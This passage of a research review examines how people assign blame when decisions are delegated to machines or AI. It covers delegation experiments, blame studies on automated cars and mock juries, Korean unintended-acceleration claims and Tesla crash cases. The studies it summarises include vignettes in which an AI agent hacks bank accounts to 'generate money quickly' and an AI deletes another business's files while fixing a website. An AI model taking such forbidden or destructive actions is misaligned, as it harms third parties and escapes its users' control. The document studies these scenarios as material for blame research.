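*Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2019) found that people felt no less responsible or guilty when they shared a decision with a computer than when they shared it with a person. The 2018 working paper of the same title describes sessions with 399 participants in which a dictator chose between an equal split and a selfish one. Some dictators decided alone. Others shared the decision with a second person or a computer, and the selfish split went ahead only if both chose it.

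On a scale from 0 to 100, dictators who decided alone felt about 14 points more responsible for the outcome than those who shared the decision with a person. Dictators who shared it with a computer felt about two points less responsible than those who shared it with a person, a difference well within the range of chance. People made slightly fewer selfish choices with a computer than with another person, but that difference was not significant either.

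This null result compares machines with people, so it does not rule out that machines relieve people of responsibility. In the same figures, sharing the decision with a computer lowered felt responsibility by about 16 points compared with deciding alone, at least as much as sharing it with a person did. The experiment also gave the computer little chance to seem different from a person, because participants knew that it copied the frequency of earlier human choices. The dictators also never handed over the decision, since either decision-maker could insist on the equal split.

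An earlier conference version, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), reported a "strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility", but the later versions do not. All the sessions took place in 2016, so the change probably came from the analysis rather than new data, which is a reason to be cautious about either conclusion.

Kirchkamp and Strobel also describe an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which only about 27% of participants delegated a decision affecting someone else to a computer rather than a person. Impartial observers rewarded participants more for delegating to a person, whatever the outcome. Hüholt and Szech found nearly the opposite, but they offered each participant only one kind of delegate and let them refuse it, whereas Gogoll and Uhl's participants had to choose between the two kinds.

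Delegating to AI does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports more cooperation in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), participants often delegated to a language model when their partners couldn't tell, and average payoffs did not fall. Partners who did know did not seem to hold the choice to delegate against anyone, since they were about as generous towards people who had chosen to delegate as towards people whose decisions had been randomly assigned to the model.

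### From the laboratory to firms and professionals

These experiments can show that a specific change, for example replacing a human delegate with a machine, affects what people do or how others treat them, but not how often companies adopt AI to avoid blame. Most participants decided alone, with a few euros or less at stake, and could not lose customers, a job or a licence. When a company automates layoffs, many people take part in the decision, and they may care far more about saving money than about anyone's guilt.

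The law also limits what a company can gain by delegating to AI. In the puzzle experiment, the affected person's response determined the decision-maker's pay. But a company whose AI system harms someone may still owe compensation, because the system cannot be a defendant. Delegation might make customers or staff less angry without reducing the compensation the company owes, unless it also changes how judges and jurors divide the blame.

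On the other hand, companies can learn from experience, unlike participants in a single session. When Bartling and Fischbacher had people play their game ten times, the losers did not become harsher towards dictators who delegated, and the dictators delegated increasingly often. Those delegates were human, but the result suggests that Feier and colleagues' participants might have begun to exploit the lighter treatment if they had seen it a few times. Some businesses already sell this service with human delegates. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a consultancy that advertised interim executives who would make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leaders could take over "untainted by any residual negative feelings".

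The nearest evidence on professionals is Freisinger and Schneider's study of a fictional layoff decision, which Hüholt and Szech summarise. People deciding for themselves were keener to delegate to an AI than people acting for someone else. In interviews, the main reason people gave was relief from responsibility. Most professionals act for a client or an employer, so they may be less tempted to delegate than the typical laboratory participant, though a study of a fictional decision is weak evidence about real layoffs.

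Researchers could look at which decisions a company automates for signs that it is trying to escape responsibility. Bartling and Fischbacher open their paper with Machiavelli's advice that princes should delegate unpopular measures and hand out favours themselves. A company that follows this advice would let software reject insurance claims or choose whom to dismiss, while its managers approved the exceptions and announced the bonuses. Even that pattern would not prove much without internal documents, since a company may automate rejections because it has so many of them.

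## How observers and jurors divide blame between people and machines

A driver who falsely blames his car gains only if other people believe him, and the same is true of a carmaker that blames the driver. In the earlier model of a driver's choice, other people's reactions determine a, the chance that a court believes an unchecked story, and affect f, the amount the driver still has to pay if the court believes him. Psychologists study such reactions mostly with vignettes, which are short invented stories. They vary a detail in the story and ask people who is to blame.

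### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) found that when a human and a machine share control of a car and both err, people blame the machine less than the human. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blame automated drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. The two teams asked about different situations, so their results need not contradict each other.

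Awad and colleagues used stories in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver kills a pedestrian. Either driver can be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the backup fails to swerve, so both err. In others, the main driver is on a safe course and the backup swerves into the pedestrian, so only the backup errs. The first study had 786 American participants. The second had 779 and added cars with a single driver. Participants rated how blameworthy each party was and how much each had caused the death, on 100-point scales. The averages below combine the two ratings. They come from the second study, as reported in an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018).

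| Who was driving | Who erred | Rating of the human | Rating of the car or its maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | Human | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Machine alone | Machine | 32.6 | 75.6 |
| Machine, with a human as backup | Both | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Human, with a machine as backup | Both | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Human, with a machine as backup | Machine only | 24.0 | 78.2 |
| Machine, with a human as backup | Human only | 83.1 | 22.1 |

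A carmaker whose software failed can gain a lot here by showing that the driver failed too. Its rating drops from 75.6 to 59.5, or to 48.5 if the software was only the backup. A driver who shows that the car also failed gains much less, since his rating drops only from 75.7 to about 70 or 73. He would gain far more by showing that only the car was at fault, but that would be hard to argue at Level 2, where it is his job to correct the software's mistakes. It works only if the car overrode him, for example by swerving when he was on a safe course.

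The carmaker's advantage may be smaller than the table suggests. In the published paper's statistical models, when both had erred, people rated the human about 17 points above the machine on a 100-point scale in the first two studies. The gap was about 11 points in a later study with 375 participants and less than 3 points in one with 2,000. All of these gaps are statistically reliable, but a 3-point gap would not change many verdicts.

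Franklin and colleagues put only one driver in each story. In their first study, 198 participants read six crash stories, and in their second, 317 participants read five. Some read about a human driver and others about an automated one making the same mistake. The automated driver got more blame in both studies. The difference was small, about five or six points out of 100 by a rough calculation from the second study's statistics.

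The machine's blame therefore fell in one set of experiments because a second driver had also erred. This doesn't explain why machines got extra blame in the other set, because the table shows almost identical ratings for a human driving alone and a machine driving alone. The difficulty of the driving may explain the extra blame. In their second study, Franklin and colleagues found it in complex situations and in novel ones, such as having to cross the central line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle, but the result for simple situations was inconclusive. The crashes in the table, where a driver only had to avoid a pedestrian, look more like the simple kind. Chance and differences between the samples could also explain some of such a small gap.

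So the later result is a better guide to a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, and the earlier one to a Level 2 car like the one in Katy. People may blame the driver of a Level 2 car partly for neglecting a duty to supervise it. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that people blame drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. Meier, Wylie and Laham removed supervision in *Who's to Blame?*, whose three studies, with 628 participants, concern people and machines that act independently and both contribute to a harm.

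### What the user asked the AI to do

A user of an AI agent can say that he asked for something harmless and the AI chose an illegal way to do it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies on how people judge such cases. In the first, 50 participants from Britain and the United States read about a man who asked a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decided by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the man's at 45. They also rated the AI as more of a cause (80 against 42) and better able to foresee the harm (68 against 38).

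The second study, with about 160 participants, varied how much the man had asked for.

| What the user did | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to get money by hacking the bank | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Told the AI to get money quickly | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Only mentioned that he needed funds | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The results resemble those for cars. The AI got most of the blame when only it did something wrong, but the human got more when both did. Users who made a vague request instead of an explicit one received 37 points less blame. In Köbis and colleagues' die-roll experiment, people cheated most when they could give a machine a vague instruction. The blame results suggest that observers would also judge those people more leniently.

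Participants knew from the story that the man had not asked for a crime. A real user would have to persuade people of that, and the AI company may have a log of exactly what he typed. A user who typed "hack the bank" can use this defence only if nobody finds the log, though someone whose request really was vague has no need to lie.

"The AI told me to do it" is a much less effective excuse. In the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. When the AI explicitly told the human to hack, participants rated the human's blame at about 87 and the AI's at about 57. When the AI only told the human to make money, they rated the human's blame at about 94 and the AI's at about 25.

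Participants also blamed the user less when the scenario included more parties. The fourth study added a developer who had skipped the security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants rated the developer as about as much of a cause as the AI. Their ratings of the user fell, although this version also said that he had left the AI unsupervised. In the fifth study, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from about 50 to 28, although he had made the same request. Both comparisons are between separate studies, not randomly assigned groups, so some of the change may come from differences between the participants. If the effect is real, a user's lawyer has a reason to describe an AI system as separate components.

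### When nobody knows who made the mistake

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. The team was either two humans or a human and an AI. An internal investigation found that the team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants. Unlike in the stories described above, it was unclear which member was responsible. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between one human and the other member, with 100 meaning that the human was entirely responsible. In some versions participants imagined being that human, and in others they judged someone else.

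| Study and perspective | Participants in study | Human paired with AI | Human paired with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: self | 302 | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2: someone else, serious harm | 602 | about 65 | 51.4 |
| 2: someone else, minor harm | 602 | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3: self | 296 | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4: someone else | 601 | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4: self | 601 | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In every comparison, people put 7 to 14 points more responsibility on a human whose teammate was an AI than on one whose teammate was human. The effect was about as large for a filing error as for falsifying clients' finances. This makes it harder for an operator to shift blame to an AI when nobody knows what happened, because outside observers start out putting nearly two thirds of the responsibility on the human.

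Nyilasy and colleagues say the effect is strong enough to overcome people's tendency to protect themselves. Their first study supports this less well than it seems to. Participants took more blame when their teammate was an AI than when it was a human colleague, but they still gave themselves only 48 points and the AI 52. They also faced no consequences for admitting fault, whereas a real loan officer could lose her job. In Dong and Bocian's study, people who imagined owning a Tesla judged themselves less harshly than other people judged another owner, which suggests that self-protection still operates when an AI is involved.

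The proposed explanation is that people think an AI has less freedom to choose what it does. In the second study, participants also rated each team member's autonomy, and those ratings statistically account for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the AI teams differed. But participants rated responsibility first, so some may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to match. In the fourth study, how much of a mind people saw in the teammate didn't explain the effect.

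This research seems to conflict with the bank-hacking experiments, in which the AI got most of the blame. The results differ because Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI had chosen the crime on its own, which gave them a reason to blame it. Participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' research had no such reason and blamed the human by default.

### What jurors do with the AI's share

Most of these experiments let people blame each party as much as they like. *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?* (Schoenherr and Thomson, 2024) reports two experiments with university students in which the responsibility ratings for operators, developers and AI added up to more than 100%. A jury that divides fault by percentage has to make the shares total 100%, so any fault it takes off one party must go to another, and it can't assign any to the AI.

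Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to the AI's share in a preregistered experiment with 199 American mock jurors. Everyone first had to pass a short course on legally relevant fault, which they defined with three tests: a lack of reasonable care, a harm that would probably not have happened otherwise, and a harm of a kind that people could foresee. Each participant then judged two of four cases, each with a $100,000 loss:

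- A fan clones an influencer's voice and shares the recordings, and a scammer uses one to convince her husband that someone has kidnapped her.
- A man with a kidney condition follows an AI's diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, and ends up in hospital.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later reproduces passages for other users, and the author loses a book deal.
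- A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix a slow website, and it deletes another business's files from their shared server.

The experiment had three phases. In the first, participants divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. In the second, the researchers told them that the AI couldn't legally bear any fault and asked them to divide it among the other three. In the third, participants learned the rules for how fault determines payments and divided it once more, while an on-screen calculator showed who would pay what.

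In the first phase, of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault. Participants blamed the AI much more often when the company's product had clearly contributed to the harm. They gave it a share of the fault in 40% of answers about the novel and 37% about the deleted files, but only 16% about the fake kidnapping and 10% about the diet.

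Some participants treated the AI almost as an independent worker. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the files and none to the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Joo found that people who see a mind in an AI blame it more and the humans less. Among the mock jurors, however, the fault they gave the AI correlated only weakly with how much they thought the AI systems they use every day can plan (0.12) or feel (0.11), and both correlations could be due to chance.

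The second phase measured blame leakage from the AI to the user or the victim. In the first phase, three participants (A, B and C) who judged the case of the novel had all assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then reassigned the AI's 15% differently. The last column shows what the author would receive if each defendant owed only its own share and the editor had no money.

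| | Victim | Deployer | User | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute benchmark | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 |
| Proportional benchmark | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | $47,100 |
| Juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 |
| Juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 |
| Juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 |

Under the absolute benchmark, the AI's whole share goes to the deployer. Juror A did that, so nothing leaked. Juror B gave the victim 2 points more than before and the user 6 more, so 8 points leaked. Juror C gave the victim 15 more and the user 10 more, so 25 points leaked. Juror C even gave the deployer less fault than when the AI had a share.

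The proportional benchmark removes the AI's 15 points and divides each remaining share by 0.85 to bring the total back to 100. B's answer matches the result after rounding, so B leaked nothing on this measure. C still gave the victim 13.2 points too many and the user 3.8 too many, about 17 in total.

The measures differ because scaling up always gives the victim and the user part of the AI's share. If the AI started with a, the victim with V and the user with U, they follow this formula:

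absolute leakage = proportional leakage + a(V + U) / (100 − a)

Here the last term is 15 × 45 / 85, or 7.9 points, which is nearly all of B's leak and about a third of C's.

Across the experiment, 97 answers gave the AI some fault. On the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of them (73%): to the victim in 23, to the user in 31 and to both in 17. On the proportional measure it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%): to the victim in 10, to the user in 13 and to both in 3. (Two answers had given the AI all the fault, which left nothing to scale up.)

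Which figure matters depends on who should answer for an AI system. An employer generally takes on an employee's whole share of fault, and if the law treated AI the same way, the absolute measure would show how far jurors depart from it. The proportional method resembles how American courts usually treat the share of a defendant who can't pay. It better tests whether jurors favour the deployer, because someone like B has only kept the other parties' relative shares the same. So the 73% doesn't show that most of these jurors wanted to protect companies.

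Both percentages also exclude answers that assigned the AI no blame. Of all 389 valid answers in the first phase, about 18% later showed leakage on the absolute measure and 7% on the proportional one. Some of the leakage may reflect participants changing their minds, because no comparison group divided the fault again with the AI still on the list. But the researchers reminded participants of their earlier answers, which makes accidental changes less likely.

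Leakage occurred in the experiment even though nobody tried to shift blame, so it can help a deployer that has said nothing false. A deployer might also encourage leakage by describing its AI as an independent agent, hoping that jurors will blame the AI first and then pass its share to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether this works, and it could backfire. One participant gave the AI's share to its maker because, if a machine can't be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

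### Whether jurors adjust fault to change who pays

Jurors who cared mainly about the victim getting paid could undo the effects of leakage by adjusting the shares of fault. Under some rules, a single percentage point makes a large difference. If a victim with 50% of the fault recovers nothing, for example, lowering her share to 49% gets her about half her loss. The third phase tested four such thresholds. Two bar the victim's claim, one if she has any fault and the other if she has at least 50%. The other two make the deployer liable for everything the victim can recover, one if the deployer has at least 1% of the fault and the other if it has at least 51%.

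Few participants changed their answers enough to cross a threshold. Of the 258 answers from people who had learned a rule with a threshold, 10 (3.9%) crossed it, nine of them in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, which had learned only rules without thresholds, 3 of 131 answers (2.3%) crossed the same thresholds. None of the four threshold rules had a statistically reliable effect by itself. Together they raised the chance of a finding on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

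The individual changes are more suggestive. One participant cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and repeated the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's from 10% to 51%, now assuming that the company had led the editor to believe the novel would be safe, a detail that wasn't in the case. Nobody who explained such a change mentioned the rule or its effect on what the victim would receive, although one wrote that the deployer "should be fined at a higher rate". Their written reasons don't show whether these participants worked backwards from the payment they wanted or reconsidered the facts.

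The test was weaker for some rules than for others. Under the rule that bars a victim with any fault, only 23% of answers began in the range where the researchers expected people to be tempted. Under the 1% rule, 88% did, but those participants had given the deployer no fault, so they would have had to assign it some. Nguyen and colleagues treat the participants' reluctance to do so as support for a proposal on joint and several liability. That reluctance also means that a deployer that benefits from leakage has little reason to fear that jurors will correct for it later.

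### How much a false account could gain

These experiments provide more information about f than about a. Participants learn the facts from the researcher, so they never have to decide whether someone is lying. Their ratings give a rough idea of how much blame a lie would shift if people believed it.

Suppose payments are proportional to the ratings in the car experiment, an honest party pays $100,000, and a court believes half of all unchecked accounts. The penalty for an exposed lie is $40,000, as in the first version of the earlier model.

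| False account | Change in rating | Saved if believed | Lying pays if checks are rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver: "the car failed too" | 75.7 to 70.2 | $7,300 | 8% |
| Carmaker: "the driver failed too" | 75.6 to 59.5 | $21,300 | 21% |
| Driver: "the car swerved and I did nothing wrong" | 84.5 to 24.0 | $71,700 | 47% |

The dollar figures are only illustrative, since nobody has shown that awards follow such ratings, but their order is informative. A driver gains little by claiming that the car also made a mistake and a great deal by claiming that only the car did, so if he lies at all, he has a reason to tell the bigger lie. A carmaker can save a useful amount just by claiming that a human also made a mistake. That saving would be much smaller if the gap between humans and machines is closer to the 3 points found in the largest study.

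There is much less evidence about a, the probability that observers believe a witness. In Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments, observers who knew nothing about the cause leaned towards blaming the human, so an unsupported claim that the AI did it probably starts at a disadvantage. But these observers marked their judgments on a slider, which doesn't measure how likely they are to believe a witness. To measure that, researchers would have to give mock jurors conflicting accounts, some of them false, and vary the supporting evidence.

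After a driver died in a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016, a rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film. Awad and colleagues report that further investigation found no evidence for it. They see the press coverage as a sign that their results hold outside the laboratory, but one crash can't establish that, and the rumour may have spread because it made a good story.

The participants in these studies also judged alone, with little or nothing at stake and without lawyers, witnesses or an injured person in front of them. Feier and colleagues' puzzle experiment used real money, but only a few euros. All the mock jurors had at least a bachelor's degree, which is not true of most real juries. Real jurors have to agree with one another, and deliberation could either correct a small individual bias or enlarge it. Franklin and colleagues expect small biases to grow in public opinion. They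 argue that if people adopt the view of the majority around them, a difference of a few points can decide whom everyone ends up blaming.

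## Drivers who blame the car, and what the crash data show

In most of the experiments on blame, researchers told participants who had made the mistake. After a real crash, investigators have to work that out, and the largest collection of cases in which they did comes from South Korea. For more than a decade, Korean drivers have blamed crashes on sudden unintended acceleration, in which a car speeds up although nobody is pressing the accelerator. Many say they were braking at the time. These disputes involve throttles and brakes rather than self-driving software, but they raise the same question as a Level 2 crash, which is whether the person or the machine made the car move.

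### Hundreds of claims and no confirmed fault

According to *Are pedal cams the answer to Korea's sudden acceleration disputes?* (Moon, 2024), the Korea Transportation Safety Authority counted 766 claims of sudden acceleration between 2010 and 2022, and official investigations traced none of them to a defect. The National Forensic Service, the government's forensic laboratory, has more detailed figures, and its two latest totals appear in *No evidence of 'unintended acceleration' in cars* (Moon, 2024) and *Most Cases Found to Be Pedal Misapplication... Sudden Acceleration Evaluation Requests Halved* (Asia Economy).

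| Period | Claims | Confirmed | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2022 (safety authority) | 766 | 0 | No defect behind any crash |
| 2013–2018 (forensic service) | 269 | Not reported | Driver error in 75% |
| 2020–2024 (forensic service) | 364 | 0 | Accelerator pressed in all 321 cases they could analyse |
| 2021–August 2025 (forensic service) | 396 | 0 | Pedal error in 340 |

The periods overlap, so adding the rows together would count many crashes twice.

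Finding no genuine case among 340 claims is good evidence that such cases are rare. If 1% of the claims had been genuine, the chance of finding none would be about 3%. But this assumes that investigators would recognise a genuine case. It also leaves out the other 56 crashes, about 14% of the total, in which the car was too badly damaged or had no recorder data.

*Acceleration Control Pedal Error (ACPE) Cases in South Korea* (Lim, 2025) gives insurance data showing about 2,000 pedal-error accidents a year. In 2023 there were 2,078, while the forensic service received 105 claims of sudden acceleration. The counts come from different sources, so the ratio of one claim for every twenty accidents is rough, but it suggests that few drivers who press the wrong pedal end up in a formal dispute about the car. Nearly half of the insurance cases happened while people were parking or pulling out, where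 the damage is often small and a driver gains little by denying the mistake.

### How investigators read the pedals

Forensic officials look first at the event data recorder, which in the Korean cases also stores the steering angle. A single reading is of little use on its own, so they compare the pedal data with what the car did. The table shows the basic logic.

| Accelerator | Brake | Speed | Likely explanation |
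|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Up | Rises | The driver's foot was on the accelerator |
| Up | Down | Rises or hardly falls | A fault in the throttle or the brakes |
| Up | Up | Rises | Cruise control, driver assistance, a throttle fault or a steep hill |
| Down | Down | Varies | The driver pressed both pedals |

Korea's best-known case fits the first row. On 1 July 2024, a car sped the wrong way down a street near Seoul City Hall and killed nine people. The 68-year-old driver said the car had accelerated by itself and the brake pedal felt hard. According to Lim, the recorder showed no braking for about five seconds before the crash, while the driver repeatedly pressed and released the accelerator. The forensic service found no mechanical defect in the accelerator or brakes.

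Moon reports that investigators also found marks from the accelerator pedal on the sole of the driver's shoe, evidence that did not depend on the car's electronics. A court issued an arrest warrant, and by October 2024 the driver was facing charges of involuntary manslaughter.

### Why a false account may be sincere

The shoe and the recorder show where the driver's foot was, but not where he thought it was. Pedal errors are unusual among mistakes because their effects keep the driver from noticing them. When the car surges, a driver who believes he is braking concludes that the brake has failed and presses harder, which makes the car go even faster.

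The details of the City Hall crash are compatible with this. A driver who thinks his brakes have failed may well pump the pedal, and if his foot is on the accelerator, pumping it would leave the same pattern of pressing and releasing. An accelerator pressed to the floor would also feel hard.

In *Identifying Pedal Misapplication Behavior Using Event Data Recorders* (2022), Smith, Sherony and colleagues applied the same reasoning to American crash data from 1997 to 2015. Drivers in an emergency press the brake hard, so a driver who hits the wrong pedal should press the accelerator much harder than in normal driving. The researchers looked for hard, fast accelerator presses in the kinds of crash that pedal errors usually cause. After weighting the sample, they found signs of an error in 4.3% of crashes, compared with a previous estimate of 0.2%.

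Researchers traditionally looked for pedal errors by searching crash reports for keywords, which works only if somebody noticed the error and wrote it down. The much higher figure from the recorders suggests that many drivers never report the mistake, perhaps because they never realise they made it. In more than half of the cases, the error began less than two seconds before the collision. Some of the 4.3% may have accelerated on purpose, though, since a hard press looks the same in the data whatever the driver intended.

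In a small Korean trial, the safety authority fitted the taxis of 60 drivers aged 65 or over with a device that stops the car from lurching forward when the driver presses the accelerator too hard near an obstacle. Over two months, three of the drivers made nine pedal errors in total, and the device prevented a crash each time, according to Asia Economy. The drivers had no crash to explain and so little reason to shift blame, which means the errors were presumably real.

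Hyundai is now extending a similar safety feature to its mass-market combustion-engine cars, and 이데일리's *'급발진 논란' 이제 그만…현대차 '페달 오조작 방지' 본격 확대* (2026) reports that this is also expected to reduce disputes over blame. However, the devices that Korea plans to require work mainly when a car is setting off at 8 km/h or less, so they would not prevent an error at road speed.

Some drivers who blame the car may not believe their own account. "Pedal error" describes only how the crash happened, and a driver can press the wrong pedal by mistake, realise it an hour later and then lie about it. The Korean totals don't separate these drivers from the ones who never realised their mistake.

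A crash in Anseong on 19 September 2026 comes closer to showing a driver changing his story. A small truck drove into people setting up a flea market and killed a woman and her son. According to *Boy, mother killed as truck runs over volunteer workers in Anseong* (Yoon, 2026), the driver first said he had mistaken the accelerator for the brake, but later claimed sudden acceleration. *'7명 사상' 안성 플리마켓 돌진사고⋯운전자 내일 구속심사* (김, 2026) reports that police asked the forensic service to examine the truck.

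He may have changed his account to escape the consequences, since the first statement was against his interest and the second would help him. If the examination shows a pedal error, that suspicion will get stronger, because he will have given the right explanation and then dropped it. But he may also have guessed, while in shock, that he had hit the wrong pedal, and then gone over the memory until he was sure he had been braking.

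### Whether checking has made drivers more honest

Claims of sudden acceleration fell sharply in 2025. The forensic service received 51 in 2021, 67 in 2022, 105 in 2023 and 133 in 2024. In the first eight months of 2025 it received 40, down from 96 in the same months of 2024. A traffic police official in Seoul told Asia Economy that many drivers used to blame the vehicle straight after an accident, but attitudes had noticeably changed as information became more widely available.

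The officer's remark is weak evidence that drivers have stopped lying because they know the recorder will expose them. It is one officer's impression, without any count of what drivers said at the scene. The officer was also describing the effect of information, which can correct an honest driver just as well as it can frighten a dishonest one. A driver who has read about pedal errors may now consider that they made one, even without fearing exposure.

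The fall in claims has other possible causes too. An official at the forensic service said that requests had surged after a suspected case in the city of Gangneung in 2022 was widely publicized, so part of the drop may be the end of that surge. Police may also have become more selective about which cases they send to the laboratory. Meanwhile, the crashes have continued. 안 (2026), in *'페달 오조작' 사고 5년 새 2배 늘어…70.5% 고령자 운전*, reports that an insurer's research institute counted 66 suspected pedal errors in the news in 2021 and 153 in 2025.

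The earlier rise in claims is hard to explain if drivers were calculating their chances. Claims more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, even though the laboratory could analyse about 86% of those it received and confirmed none. In the worked model, a lie saves $40,000 on average if nobody checks it. With an 86% chance of exposure, lying would lose money on average for anyone facing a penalty of more than about $6,600. Drivers may not have known about the recorder, or they may have expected no extra penalty for a false claim and so had nothing to lose by trying. Sincerity would explain the rise equally well, since a driver who is sure that he braked expects the data to clear him.

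### When the recorder might be wrong

Drivers who dispute these findings can reasonably object that a car's recorder doesn't directly measure what the driver's foot does. In a car with an electronic throttle, a sensor on the pedal sends a signal to the engine's computer, and the recorder stores data from the car's electronics. If the sensor or the software is faulty, the car could accelerate and the recorder could show a pressed pedal when the driver hadn't pressed it. An investigator who treats that reading as proof that the driver pressed the pedal would never find this kind of fault, however many cases he examined. The zero out of 340 is therefore much better evidence against faults that leave the pedal reading intact than against faults that corrupt it.

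This worry has some support. A contributor to *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, recalls that in Toyota's own bench tests the event recorder sometimes failed to record events that had certainly happened. Missing events makes a recorder unreliable, but it is a different failure from recording several seconds of pressure on the accelerator that never happened.

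The discussion takes its name from Bookout v. Toyota, the main support for the objection. Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Camry in Oklahoma when it sped down a ramp, crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died, and Bookout spent two months recovering. In October 2013 a jury awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and the Schwarz family, and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Toyota Electronics = Guilty In Bookout*. The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that it was the first jury to accept that an electronic flaw had caused a Toyota to accelerate. Toyota settled by the next morning, before the jury could set punitive damages.

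Two software experts for the plaintiffs had reviewed the Camry's source code, and both called the throttle system defective and dangerous, with bugs and gaps in its failsafes, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013). They described how a small corruption in the computer's memory could stop one of the programs that controlled the engine and leave the throttle open, with no failsafe to close it. If the same failure also stopped the pedal reading from updating, a recorder could keep storing an old value after the driver had lifted his foot.

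The verdict shows that a driver who blames the car can persuade a jury that has heard the evidence, which the Korean totals would not lead anyone to expect. It doesn't establish what happened on that ramp. A civil jury needs only the greater weight of the evidence, and one participant in the mailing-list discussion pointed out that the trial evidence described plausible ways for the software to cause acceleration but did not directly link them to the crash. Toyota had successfully defended itself in three earlier trials, according to International Business Times' *Oklahoma Jury Finds Toyota Liable For Sudden Acceleration Fault*. Sistrunk (2013), in *Jury Finds Toyota Not Liable In Bellwether Crash Case*, reported that two weeks before Bookout, a California jury rejected a claim that a 2006 Camry was defective because it lacked a system that lets the brake override the accelerator.

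Evidence that doesn't pass through the car's electronics avoids this problem. The mark on the shoe in the City Hall case is one example, but a pedal camera, which films the driver's feet, is more reliable. After a taxi crash in the Itaewon district of Seoul in November 2023, the driver claimed unintended acceleration, but the footage showed his foot on the accelerator. This is only one case, but a faulty sensor in the car can't explain the footage.

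A week after the City Hall crash, a Korean lawmaker introduced a bill to require carmakers to install pedal cameras. According to Moon's article on the cameras, the transport minister opposed the bill the next day, arguing that no other country required them and that a mandate could cause trade friction, and suggested that drivers buy their own. Voluntary cameras would help careful drivers prove their case. They would do less against false claims, because drivers who own the footage can withhold it when it shows them pressing the wrong pedal, much as a carmaker can withhold an unfavourable log.

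### Katy: an override that nobody has explained

The Korean figure of zero should not be applied to driver assistance, where software does control the speed. *ADAS 사고 분석 36건… 23건 '특이사항 없음' 종결* (신, 2026) covers 36 Korean technical analyses of crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Investigators closed 23 without finding anything unusual, but some of the others led to recalls or free repairs, all concerning automatic emergency braking. In the United States, NHTSA is investigating 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using self-driving software, according to *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026). A driver who blames the software therefore starts with a more believable claim than one who says that the pedal moved by itself.

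The NTSB found that the driver in the Katy crash had engaged the self-driving system and then overridden it with the accelerator. He said he was delivering food and had changed the music on the touch screen before he eventually "passed out", according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026).

According to court records reported by ABC7 Chicago, the car was supposed to turn left, but the accelerator went down and the steering wheel turned right, and within six seconds the pedal was on the floor. The driver had already used the software for several deliveries without trouble.

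At least three explanations put his foot on that pedal, and they have very different implications for his honesty:

- He pressed it on purpose, perhaps because he found the software too slow. His phone searches fit this, and if it is true, his account of passing out is probably a lie.
- He meant to brake and hit the wrong pedal. A fully pressed accelerator is common in such errors, as Smith and colleagues found. But he never said that he had tried to brake.
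- He lost consciousness or fell asleep with his foot on the pedal. Tesla's head of AI wrote that the accelerator stayed down even after the crash, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). A limp foot would do that, although so would a panicking one.

The turn of the steering wheel doesn't rule out an unconscious driver, because software can turn a wheel too, even during an override. The published accounts of the court records don't establish who or what turned it.

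Some news coverage went beyond the evidence. According to the headline on Condon's article, investigators found that a human had been steering, and The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* presented it as an NTSB finding that the driver caused the crash. The preliminary report doesn't identify who was steering or determine the probable cause. The driver has been charged with manslaughter but has not been convicted.

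A similar override happened earlier, in August 2020. According to InsideEVs, a 75-year-old driver in Saratoga, California, pressed the accelerator of a Tesla with Autopilot engaged, hit a minivan and then crashed into a pickup truck at about 110 mph.

### Spring: a false story with no liar

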